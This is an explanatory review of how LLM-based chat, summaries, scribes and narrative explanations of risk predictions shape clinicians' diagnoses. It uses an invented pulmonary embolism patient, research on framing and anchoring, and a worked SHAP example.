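# Conversational and narrative AI in clinical decision support

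## What conversational and narrative decision support are

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about care. For most of its history, it presented advice as an alert, a score or a chart. In the last few years, much of it has begun to use ordinary language, such as a reply in a chat window, a paragraph that explains a prediction or a summary of a patient's medical record. This change was made possible by large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. Some versions also take images or speech. Decision support is conversational when the clinician can question the system in ordinary language over several turns. It is narrative when it presents its content as connected prose that links facts by cause or sequence, and many products are both.

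*From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support from the administrative and monitoring systems of the 1950s and 1960s to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, such as MYCIN and CASNET, which applied rules that imitated a specialist's reasoning. MYCIN, which advised on antibiotics, used a limited form of dialogue in which the doctor typed short answers to the program's questions. Later systems used statistics and neural networks and usually gave a single output. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 opinion article by Dinc and Ardic, describes these later systems as reactive because they produced a recommendation or a risk score but could not carry out any further steps.

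### One patient in an older system and in five newer ones

Mrs Ellis, an invented patient, is 61 and had a knee replacement three weeks ago. She comes to an emergency department breathless, with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C. Her pulse is 112, she is breathing 24 times a minute, and her oxygen saturation is a low 91%. The triage nurse has written "chest infection?" on the front sheet. Mrs Ellis has an undiagnosed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung.

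An older rule-based alert checks a few of these values against fixed limits. One common rule for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, applies when the pulse is above 90 and the breathing rate is above 20. Mrs Ellis meets both conditions, so an alert reading "possible sepsis" appears on the doctor's screen. A risk score uses a statistical model that weighs perhaps twenty items from her record and gives her a 30% risk of pulmonary embolism. The doctor can act on the alert or the score, or dismiss it, but can't get any more information from either.

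In **open chat**, the doctor describes the case herself in an empty text field. Suppose she types that a woman three weeks out from a knee replacement is breathless with a cough and low oxygen, and asks what to consider. The model will probably return a list with pulmonary embolism near the top, and she can then ask which test would distinguish it from pneumonia. If she instead types "antibiotic for pneumonia, age 61", she will probably get an antibiotic recommendation. The model has only the information she types, which depends on what she already thinks about the case.

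Narrow questions like these seem to be common. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 US clinicians work through two difficult cases with access to an LLM. In 86% of encounters, the clinicians used it to look up a guideline, a dose or a contraindication, and in about 40% they asked at least one follow-up question. The sample was very small and both cases were mainly about treatment, so the figures may not apply to puzzling diagnoses.

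**A conversation about a model's prediction** starts from the 30%, which a separate model trained on hospital records has produced. The doctor can use an LLM to ask what the figure would be without the operation, or how often the prediction model has been wrong for patients like this one. The LLM reruns the prediction model or looks up its test results, then puts the answer into words. The figure is based on data about past patients, which is an advantage over open chat. But if the prediction model has no input for calf pain, then whatever the doctor asks, the figure can't take calf pain into account.

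**A prose explanation** also starts from a prediction, but the doctor may not be able to reply to it. It is often based on feature attributions, numbers that show how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. For example, if the average patient in this department has an 8% risk, Mrs Ellis's operation might add 12 percentage points, her fast pulse 7 and her low oxygen 6, while her cough subtracts 3, giving 30%. An LLM might then write that she had surgery three weeks ago, which makes clots more likely, and that a clot that has travelled to the lung would account for her fast pulse and low oxygen. The LLM supplied the claim about a travelling clot from general medical knowledge, since the attributions only show how the model's output changed, not what is happening in her body. The claim happens to be true here, but an LLM could write an equally fluent paragraph for a wrong prediction.

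**An AI-written patient summary** counts as decision support, even though it appears to give no advice, because it provides patient-specific information for a decision, and a hurried doctor may read little else. Suppose an LLM condenses Mrs Ellis's eleven years of records into eight lines. One version might open with her two earlier chest infections and mention her knee last, while another might open with the knee, and both could be accurate.

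**An assistant that listens to the consultation** records the doctor and patient through a microphone and drafts the clinical note. These products are called ambient scribes, and some can also suggest questions or diagnoses. For Mrs Ellis, a useful question to suggest would be one about her legs. Scribes can make errors as basic as confusing who said what. One clinician told Rahdari and colleagues about a scribe that had recorded the doctor's remark about a swollen hand in the history as the patient's complaint.

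Most US physicians now use AI at work, though more for reading and writing than for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question named at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The association's headline figure of 81% includes those who were unsure which tools their practice had.) In the same survey, 39% used AI for summaries of research and standards of care, 28% for chart summaries and 17% for help with diagnosis. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports a higher figure from a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, of whom 89% had used AI for work in the past year and only 20% had had any formal training in it. That survey counted any use within a year, while the association asked about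 tools now in the practice, which may explain part of the gap. Diagnosis was also a minority of use in the logs of OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 703,265 US clinicians used the platform in June 2026 and that diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries over the study period. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that the company supplied those data and employs three of the study's co-authors. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* describes an earlier UK poll of over 2,100 general practitioners in which use looked much lower, with 13% using tools from their practice, 11% using tools they had found for themselves, and 4% using both.

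### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

How any of these systems affects a diagnosis depends on the point at which it enters the doctor's reasoning, and doctors start reasoning before they have all the facts. Within a minute or two of hearing about Mrs Ellis, an experienced doctor will have a few possible diagnoses in mind. These early hypotheses guide the questions the doctor asks and the tests she orders, and so determine which facts she sees.

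The hypotheses come largely from memory. Researchers on medical reasoning use the term *illness script* for a clinician's remembered pattern of a disease: who tends to get it, what goes wrong in the body, and what signs and symptoms it causes. A script for pneumonia might describe an older patient or a smoker with a lung infection that causes fever, cough and crackles through the stethoscope. One for pulmonary embolism might describe a patient with recent surgery or long immobility, a clot that has travelled from the leg, sudden breathlessness, a fast pulse and often a chest that sounds clear. Mrs Ellis matches part of each, so a doctor is likely to recall pneumonia if the first thing they hear is "cough and fever", but pulmonary embolism if it is "three weeks after a knee replacement".

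The doctor uses the scripts to form a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, usually in order of likelihood. The doctor then looks for findings that distinguish between them. A cough helps little here because it fits both conditions. A swollen calf would help much more, and a CT scan of the lung arteries could show whether there is a clot. The doctor also weighs how dangerous each condition is. A clot can kill within hours, so it is worth ruling out even at odds too low to justify testing for something harmless.

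Anchoring and premature closure are two errors that recur in the experiments on AI advice. Anchoring is staying too close to the first judgement or piece of information. If the doctor anchors on the nurse's "chest infection?", she may read the low oxygen as a sign of severe pneumonia when it should have made her doubt the label. Premature closure is ending the search once a diagnosis seems good enough. The X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung, which a clot can also cause, but the doctor prescribes antibiotics and moves to the next patient, even though she knows what a pulmonary embolism looks like. Rahdari and colleagues, drawing on decades of earlier research, write that such errors come less from missing knowledge than from how clinicians direct their attention when information is plentiful, goals compete and a decision cannot wait for all the evidence.

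The five newer forms enter this process at different points. A summary may reach the doctor before she has any hypothesis, and may supply the first one. Chat usually comes later, since she needs some idea of the problem before she can ask a question. The same LLM could therefore anchor her on a hypothesis through one interface and help her reconsider it through another.

### How experiments measure an interface

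Most experiments use a vignette, a short written case, instead of a real patient. Every participant faces the same problem, and the researchers know the right answer and can put an error in the AI's advice without harming anyone. Good vignettes take work to prepare. Rahdari and colleagues based theirs on the de-identified records of real patients and had two experts check each case for accuracy and plausibility. They showed participants the scenario first, then each task, and the treatment options last.

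The weakness is that somebody has already picked out the facts that matter, which is a large part of diagnosis in a real emergency department. This also makes the AI look better than it is. Rahdari and colleagues cite a systematic review of 519 evaluations of LLMs in health care, only 5% of which used real patient data, and other research in which models did worse on long, unstructured notes than on tidy summaries.

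Researchers also need a comparison, so they randomly assign clinicians to an AI group or a control group. What the trial can show depends on what the control group receives. If the controls have only their usual reference sources, the trial tests the model and interface together. In an early trial of this kind, access to a chatbot alone did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. To isolate one feature, researchers must give the controls the same advice from the same model in a different form. To test the prose explanation, for example, they would show one group "30%" with the paragraph and the other group "30%" alone.

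The simplest way to score an answer is to check whether the final diagnosis is right. Many researchers prefer a rubric, which also gives credit for the reasoning. For Mrs Ellis, it might give points for listing both pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, naming findings for and against each, settling on the embolism and ordering the scan. The graders should not know which group wrote the answer. A rubric gives credit for partial progress, but it can also reward an answer for being longer and better organised, which an LLM helps with even when it doesn't improve the reasoning.

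Other measures concern what clinicians do with the advice. Adherence is the share of cases in which the clinician's final answer matches the AI's. It is easy to count but hard to interpret, because it includes cases in which the clinician would have given the same answer without the AI. In stronger designs, researchers therefore record clinicians' answers before and after the advice and count the changes. Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Measuring over-reliance requires a fair number of cases in which the AI is wrong, so researchers often plant errors, which do lower clinicians' scores.

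### Why average accuracy can mislead

A short formula connects these measures to the figure that most trials report first:

A = p·h1 + (1 − p)·h0

Here A is the clinician's final accuracy with the AI's help, and p is the share of cases the AI gets right. The clinician's accuracy is h1 on the cases where the AI is right and h0 on those where it is wrong. The formula is a weighted average, so it holds for any interface. When each case has a single right answer, 1 − h1 is the rate of under-reliance. The rate of over-reliance is at most 1 − h0, because a clinician can reject the AI's wrong answer and give a different wrong answer.

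Two hypothetical interfaces to the same model can lead to the same average accuracy but different errors. The cautious interface gives a diagnosis with the evidence for and against it, and the persuasive one gives a confident, well-written account. When the AI is right, clinicians reach the right diagnosis in 90% of cases with the cautious interface and 95% with the persuasive one (h1 = 0.90 and 0.95). When the AI is wrong, they do so in 30% and 10% of cases (h0 = 0.30 and 0.10). If the AI is right in 80% of cases, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 with the cautious interface and 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78 with the persuasive one, so a trial that reported only the average would show no difference. But in the 200 of every 1,000 cases where the AI is wrong, clinicians reach the right diagnosis 60 times with the cautious interface and 20 times with the persuasive one. Adherence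 would not help to choose between the interfaces either. If every wrong answer in those 200 cases is the AI's own, adherence is 86% with the cautious interface and 94% with the persuasive one, and the higher figure could easily be mistaken for success.

| Share of cases the AI gets right (p) | Accuracy with the cautious interface | Accuracy with the persuasive interface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 66% | 61% |
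| 0.80 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 87% | about 91% |

Compared with the other interface, the persuasive one gains 5 percentage points when the AI is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, so it does better on average only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time (p > 0.8). Above that threshold, it has the better average even though it misleads more.

The formula leaves out two comparisons that a trial has to supply. The first is with clinicians working on the same cases without AI. If they would correctly answer 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong, then an h0 of 0.30 means the advice lowered their accuracy on those cases by 10 percentage points, and an h0 of 0.10 means it lowered it by 30. The second is with the AI alone. A clinician with AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if she corrects more wrong answers than she discards right ones. At p = 0.95, a clinician using the cautious interface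 corrects 15 errors in 1,000 cases but discards 95 right answers, so her accuracy is 87%, compared with 95% for the AI alone.

Most trials tested models from 2023 to 2025, and clinicians now have newer ones. If a newer model is right more often, the old average no longer applies, and a comparison between two interfaces may come out differently, whether it ended in a tie or a clear win. A reader can make a rough forecast by putting in a new value of p, but only if the trial reports h1 and h0 separately rather than just A.

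The forecast is rough because h1 and h0 are unlikely to stay constant. A clinician who has seen the AI succeed many times in a row will probably check it less. The errors that remain in a better model may also be hard to spot, in cases that clinicians find difficult anyway. Both effects would lower h0, but the average would barely change. At p = 0.95, a fall in h0 from 0.30 to 0.10 lowers the cautious interface's average from 87% to 86%. Among the 50 patients in 1,000 whom the AI misdiagnoses, correct diagnoses would fall from 15 to 5.

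A p of 0.95 on vignettes does not guarantee a p of 0.95 on a ward. With long, untidy notes and incomplete histories, a 2026 model may well be closer to the middle row of the table, where the persuasive interface has no advantage on average and does more damage when the AI is wrong.

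## How the telling of a case shapes the diagnosis

By the time a doctor gets a patient's facts, somebody has usually arranged them, such as the triage nurse, a colleague handing over at the end of a shift, the writer of the last discharge letter, or now sometimes an LLM. The result is a case presentation, an ordered account of the patient's history, findings and tests that a clinician reasons from. Its writer decides what goes in the opening line, what order the rest comes in, what to leave out, and which facts to join with words such as "because" or "after". These choices can steer the reader towards one diagnosis even if every statement is true.

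### One patient, two presentations

Mrs Ellis's case could reach the doctor like this:

> A 61-year-old woman with two previous chest infections has a cough, a temperature of 37.9°C and breathlessness. Her X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung. Her oxygen saturation is 91%, she is breathing 24 times a minute and her pulse is 112. She had a knee replacement three weeks ago.

Or like this:

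> A 61-year-old woman who had a knee replacement three weeks ago is breathless. Her pulse is 112, she is breathing 24 times a minute and her oxygen saturation is 91%. She has a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C. Her X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung. She has had two previous chest infections.

Both versions contain the same facts. Doctors often call the opening line the one-liner, and they use it to tell the listener what sort of problem to think about. In the pneumonia version, the opening line suggests a lung infection, so the knee replacement looks like background when it appears later. The embolism version mentions the operation first, so the reader is already thinking of a clot when the cough and the shadow come up.

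A doctor who followed the rules of probability would give the same answer to both versions of the case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that embolism starts out a quarter as likely as pneumonia, which gives odds of 0.25. Recent surgery is six times as common in patients with embolism as in patients with pneumonia, and a cough with a raised temperature is half as common. If the two findings are independent given the diagnosis, the odds become 0.25 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75, or a 43% chance of embolism if these are the only two possible diagnoses. Multiplying in a different order gives the same result, so if doctors answer the two versions differently, the difference comes from how the case was told.

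Leaving a fact out does a different kind of damage, because the reader can't recover it however carefully she reasons. Writers short of space tend to cut from the end. If the pneumonia version loses its last sentence, it loses a factor of six, and the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, an 11% chance. Unsupported causal links are harder to spot than either problem. "Her cough has gone to her chest, leaving her short of oxygen" sounds like a description, but "leaving" implies that one caused the other, a diagnosis that nobody has made.

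### Deciding from a story instead of the evidence

Much of the psychology here comes from research on juries. Like a thick medical record, trial evidence is long, out of order and full of gaps, and one item often makes sense only in the light of another. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) proposed that people cope with such material by building a causal summary of it, then decide from the summary rather than the raw evidence. A juror's summary is a story made up of initiating events, goals, actions and consequences. The juror fills gaps with general knowledge and then looks for the verdict that best fits the story.

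In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) name three properties that make a juror accept a story and feel sure of it. *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. *Coherence* combines consistency (no contradictions), plausibility (a match with how the world usually works) and completeness (no missing parts). *Uniqueness* is the absence of a rival story that is also coherent, and a juror who sees such a rival should become less confident. For Mrs Ellis, pneumonia has good coverage and is perfectly coherent, but it is not unique, because embolism also accounts for nearly everything. A doctor who considers both will be unsure and order a scan, but one who has thought only of pneumonia has no reason to doubt it.

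Pennington and Hastie tested whether the ease of building a story could change a verdict. They played 130 college students a taped summary of a real murder trial, made up of 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. All the students heard the same 100 statements, with the prosecution's first. What varied was the order within each side. Story order followed the sequence of the original events, and witness order followed the sequence in which witnesses had testified. The share of students who voted guilty changed a great deal:

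| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The two conditions in which the sides had different kinds of order differed by 47 percentage points, although the content was the same. When both sides had the same kind of order, the effects roughly cancelled out. In later experiments on the model, mock jurors remembered the evidence equally well however easy the story was to build. This counts against the common idea that stories persuade because people remember them better. The order seems to affect how people connect the facts.

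It is uncertain how far this applies to medicine. Hastie and Pennington give the physician's mental model of a patient as another example of the same process, but the people in the experiment were students judging a killing. Human motives connect the events in a crime story, and lung disease has no equivalent. A jury also hears the rival story from the other lawyer, a safeguard that most hospitals lack. A doctor who reads a handover note usually gets one story, from someone who already believes it.

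### Why a fuller story can seem more likely

Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, but it can't make the story more probable. The probability that two things are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). If 20 of every 1,000 patients with a certain disease have a weak arm, then at most 20 have both a weak arm and a cough.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right because every bank teller who is active in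 the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman put medical questions to 103 internists, specialists in adult medicine. One question described a 55-year-old woman with a confirmed pulmonary embolism ten days after a gallbladder operation. The doctors ranked six possibilities by how likely she was to experience them. One was hemiparesis, a partial paralysis of one side of the body, which is very unusual in embolism. Another was hemiparesis with breathlessness, a typical symptom of embolism. The combination can't be more likely than hemiparesis, because every patient with both symptoms has hemiparesis. Yet across five problems of this type, between 73% and 100% of the doctors ranked the combination above the unlikely symptom, with an average of 91%. A separate group of 32 physicians ranked the same symptoms by how representative they were of the patient's condition, and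 their rankings almost matched the probability rankings (a correlation above 0.95). The internists seem to have judged how closely each answer resembled an embolism, and adding breathlessness increases the resemblance.

Tversky and Kahneman checked whether the doctors had read "hemiparesis" as "hemiparesis and nothing else", which would make their ranking sensible. They had told the doctors that the patient could have several of the conditions, and when they asked 62 of them, 60 said they had taken the symptom to be one among others. When another 24 physicians were confronted with their own errors in a group discussion, most looked surprised and dismayed and did not defend their answers. Other psychologists still argue that much of the effect comes from how people interpret ordinary words such as "and" and "probable". The error is also much less common when the question asks how many people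 out of a given number fit each description. So the 91% shows how doctors respond to questions in the form that clinical prose usually takes, and probably doesn't measure a fixed defect in their reasoning.

The rule matters for case presentations because a writer can add two sorts of detail. An observed detail, such as a swollen calf, is evidence and can properly raise the probability of an embolism. An inferred detail adds a claim that might be wrong. Suppose Mrs Ellis has a 30% chance of an embolism, and two-thirds of such clots start in the operated leg. The story "a clot formed in her leg after the operation and travelled to her lung" then has a 20% chance of being true, though it explains more than the word "embolism" and most people would find it more convincing. Observed and inferred details can be hard to tell apart in fluent prose.

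### What a diagnosis named at triage does to testing

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied anchoring in real emergency departments, in a setting very close to Mrs Ellis's. They used records of 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2011 to 2018 by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, the reason mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure).

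Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of visits when the nurse had mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when the nurse hadn't. These figures compare visits to the same physician and adjust for age, pulse, recent surgery, cancer and other differences. When the nurse had mentioned heart failure, doctors who did test for pulmonary embolism took about 15 minutes longer to do so. Doctors also ordered the blood test that checks for worsening heart failure more often in these visits (78.0% against 71.1%).

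The researchers checked whether less testing was justified, since a nurse who writes "heart failure" may have noticed something that makes an embolism less likely. They counted embolisms diagnosed within 30 days and found almost the same rate in both groups, 1.2% with the label and 1.1% without. In the emergency department, doctors diagnosed an embolism in 0.08% of labelled visits and 0.23% of the others. They therefore caught about 7% of the eventual embolisms on the day of the visit when the label was there and about 21% when it wasn't, although the 7% is based on only a handful of patients. Given the margin of error on the 30-day rates, labelled patients could have had about a fifth fewer embolisms, but that would not account for a third less testing.

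Nobody assigned the labels at random, so this is not proof. Patients who blame their heart failure may tell the nurse and the doctor the same thing, in which case the patient's own account is what anchors the doctor. The nurse may also know things that are not in the record. The patients were almost all men, with an average age of 72, and the researchers did not know whether the delays harmed anyone. Even so, the whole pattern is hard to explain unless the label on the front sheet, or the conversation behind it, changed what doctors looked for.

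### Rewriting and reordering the same facts

Experiments with vignettes are less realistic but give researchers control over the wording. For *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), Popovich and colleagues wrote two versions of each of two cases, one that pointed towards a particular diagnosis and one that pointed away from it. They tested these on emergency and internal medicine doctors, both consultants and registrars. According to JournalFeed's *Framing Bias*, the odds of a doctor listing pulmonary embolism were 79 times higher with the version that pointed towards it, and more senior training did not reduce the effect. Because the study had only 69 participants, the confidence interval was wide, from 4.4 to about 1,400, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

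In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) gave the same cases to 39 US emergency physicians and asked each for three possible diagnoses. The version that highlighted embolism opened with the recent surgery and used textbook words such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The neutral version scattered the same findings and described them as "blood-tinged sputum" and "heart rate of 110". Doctors who read the highlighted version were again more likely to name embolism. Among the 32 doctors who named it, those who read that version had about 14 times the odds of putting it first, though here too the interval was wide (2.2 to 86). Half the experiment used a 62-second timer, which had no clear effect on whether doctors thought of embolism. The second case, a chronic lung disease, failed as a test because only 9% of the doctors named the disease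 in either version.

Since embolism was the intended answer, the result is also evidence that the way a case is told can help doctors diagnose it. The doctors who read the neutral version had every fact they needed, but some still missed the diagnosis. Putting the typical features together at the start, in the words doctors learned them by, seems to make the illness script easier to recognise. The experiment changed order and vocabulary together, so it can't show which mattered more. A writer can produce the helpful version only if they already suspect the right disease.

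Changing only the order of information in a case can change how likely doctors think a diagnosis is. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent 400 family physicians a short case of a young woman with pain on passing urine, and 315 returned usable answers. Half received the history and physical examination first, and half received them last. After reading only her main complaint, both groups put the chance of a urinary infection at about 67%. After both had read the same full case, the group that received the history and examination first put the chance at 50.9%, and the group that received them last put it at 59.1%. Doctors gave those findings more weight when they came last. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found the same pattern with a possible transient ischaemic attack, a brief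 stroke-like episode. Physicians thought it less likely when a history of lung cancer came at the end of the case instead of the beginning, and experienced physicians were as susceptible as less experienced ones.

Those results seem to contradict anchoring, which predicts that early facts count for more. A newer experiment suggests one way to reconcile the two. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had 58 medical students diagnose 12 cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading finding, such as old prostate cancer in a man who actually had cirrhosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average accuracy was 0.27 without the misleading finding, 0.17 when it came at the end and 0.11 when it came at the start. The difference between start and end was not statistically significant. But students spent less time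 per word on the case only when the finding came at the start, as one would expect if they had settled on an answer early and skimmed the rest.

Bergus and colleagues named a disease and asked doctors for its probability, so the doctors didn't have to think of the disease themselves, and the latest fact was the freshest in their minds. Al Essa and colleagues asked students an open question, where the opening of a case can determine which diseases come to mind at all. Real diagnosis is closer to the open question, so the opening line probably matters more than the closing one. However, this inference compares different tasks and different people, and the students were beginners told to work fast and trust their first impressions.

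### Wording that changes how clinicians see the patient

A case presentation can also affect what the reader thinks of the patient. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* describes three forms of stigmatising language: labelling someone as different ("substance abuser"), assigning blame ("noncompliant") and suggesting danger ("combative"). Expressing doubt about a patient's account is another form. "Mrs Ellis claims she can't catch her breath" reports the same symptom as "Mrs Ellis can't catch her breath", but encourages the reader to discount it. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a 2024 scoping review, cites a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing doubting or stigmatising language than notes about White patients.

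Stigmatising wording seems to be common in clinical notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of admission, consultation and discharge notes, shares so high that the definition must have been broad. *Words Matter* (2026) describes vignette studies in which clinicians who read a stigmatising version of a case formed more negative attitudes to the patient. Such attitudes do not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis. If they do, the most likely reason is that a doctor who doubts the patient asks fewer questions and takes the answers less seriously.

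### When an LLM writes the summary

An LLM that summarises a patient's records has to select, order, word and connect the facts, just as a human writer does. Goodman, Yi and Morgan made this point in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a 2024 article in *JAMA*. They noted that summaries of the same document can differ in which conditions they list and which parts of the history they stress. In one of their examples, the patient had chills and a cough, and the model's summary added a fever, a one-word error that completed the illness script for pneumonia.

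An added fever is easy to find by comparing each sentence of the summary with the record, but an omission is harder to find because there is no sentence to check. Whether a missing fact matters also depends on the diagnosis, which nobody has made yet. Mrs Ellis's knee replacement matters little if she has pneumonia, but it is the most important fact in her record if she has a clot. Any measured omission rate therefore depends on who listed the facts that should appear and what they thought the summary was for. A low rate on a list written for routine follow-up would be weak evidence that the summary includes what a clinician needs in an emergency.

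Small changes in wording can make an AI summary misleading. Two chest infections in eleven years might become "recurrent chest infections". A nurse's "chest infection?" might lose its question mark, and the doctor would then read a guess as a finding. Either error could pass a quick accuracy check, and Ly and colleagues' results suggest that such a label can discourage a doctor from testing for anything else. A model that stays close to its sources may also repeat their stigmatising phrases. In a summary, those phrases may appear with no author or date, which makes them harder to discount than in a colleague's note.

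The usual safeguard is for a clinician to review the text, but thorough review takes time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a system in which a small LLM, Qwen3-8B, drafts reports for patients with long-term conditions and each passage appears beside a chart of the data behind it. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts. They changed only about 8% of the content, raised one minor safety concern and rated the quality about equal to that of their own reports (4.86 on a scale where 5 meant equal). Yet they did not report saving time, because they felt responsible for every line and checked it all. The pilot was tiny and tested reports for patients, not chart summaries for diagnosis. The problem is probably worse for chart summaries, since a doctor can catch omissions only by reading the record that the summary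 was supposed to spare her.

The earlier formula also applies to a summary's opening line, with p as the share of cases in which the line points to the right problem. Clinicians should find the diagnosis more often in those cases, as Monick and Zhang's doctors did, but they may do worse than with no summary when the line points elsewhere.

None of the studies above measured that loss for AI-written text. The framing experiments used human-written vignettes, and Zhang and colleagues asked physicians to rate drafts, not make a diagnosis. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to read either an AI-written narrative of a real record or the same facts in a structured table. It would score their diagnoses and report separate results for cases where the narrative leads with the wrong problem. A third group, given the full record, would show the effect of what both formats leave out.

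Developers can change the opening line without waiting for that trial. Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians a patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis, a rule an LLM can easily follow. Removing the context as well would be a mistake, because the neutral vignettes show that doctors can overlook a disease when its typical features are scattered. "Breathless, three weeks after a knee replacement" gives the doctor the fact most likely to make her think of a clot, without naming a disease. Developers could also put the evidence before the conclusion. In *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) watched 13 radiologists and trainees explain chest X-rays to colleagues. They typically pointed to a region, named what they saw, said what it might mean and then suggested a next step, expressing doubt throughout. Kaufman and Kirsh argue that doctors would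 find AI explanations easier to question if they followed a similar order, though they did not test the idea.

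## Model predictions explained as stories

A narrative explanation describes the calculation behind a prediction, such as Mrs Ellis's 30% risk, whereas a patient summary retells a medical record. Because the explanation mentions her operation and pulse, a reader can easily mistake it for an account of what is wrong with her.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

After a prediction model estimates a patient's risk, a second program calculates the feature attributions. The most common method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's estimated risk and a reference risk.

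An input's effect usually depends on which other inputs the model already has. SHAP therefore adds the input to every possible group of the others, notes how far the prediction moves each time, and takes a weighted average. For input i in a model with M inputs, the attribution is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and the sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. f(S) is the model's prediction when it has the patient's values for the inputs in S and reference values for the rest. The first bracket is the weight, and the second is the change in the prediction from adding i.

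Suppose a cut-down model of embolism risk has only two inputs, recent surgery and pulse. For Mrs Ellis it gives these results:

| Patient facts the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8% |
| Recent operation only | 17% |
| Fast pulse only | 12% |
| Both | 27% |

With two inputs, both weights are ½. The operation adds 9 percentage points if it comes first (17 − 8) and 15 if it comes second (27 − 12), so its attribution is ½ × 9 + ½ × 15 = 12. The pulse adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its attribution is 7. Adding both attributions to the starting value of 8 gives the full prediction, 8 + 12 + 7 = 27.

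The table shows that the model would give Mrs Ellis a risk of 12% if she hadn't had the operation. That is a fall of 15 points, although the 12 points listed for the operation are easy to misread as the size of the fall. A simpler method, Occlusion-1, gives the 15 directly by resetting one input and leaving the others alone. Its results are easier to put into a sentence, but they don't add up to the prediction. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) describe a patient with a predicted cancer risk of 31.9%, for whom the increases listed by Occlusion-1 total about 111 percentage points. With either method, the numbers for the same prediction also depend on the choice of reference patient. Rago and colleagues used a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker.

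### From attributions to a story, and back again

An LLM then writes the explanation. In a typical set-up, which Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, used in their tests, the LLM receives a description of the data and the task, the prediction, the person's values and the SHAP attributions, with an instruction to write five sentences. From the two-input model, a faithful story about Mrs Ellis might be:

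> The model puts Mrs Ellis's risk of pulmonary embolism at 27%, compared with 8% for the average patient here. Her recent operation accounts for 12 of the 19 extra percentage points, and her fast pulse for the other 7.

A less careful LLM might write this instead:

> Mrs Ellis is at high risk because she has hardly walked since her operation. Blood has pooled in her leg and clotted, and the strain on her heart explains her fast pulse.

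The second story is medically better but explains the model's prediction less accurately. The model has no input for walking, so the first cause is invented, and Mrs Ellis may have been doing her exercises every day. The model uses her pulse only as a number that tends to be higher in patients with clots, and has no information about why hers is high. The story also presents the clot as a fact, although a risk of 27% means that about three in four such patients have no embolism.

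The last step is to check the story against the numbers. A program can test whether the story gives each input the right direction, rank and value. Causes added by the story are harder to find, because someone has to read each sentence and trace it to an input. A sentence that matches no input is general medical knowledge at best, and should be labeled as such or left out.

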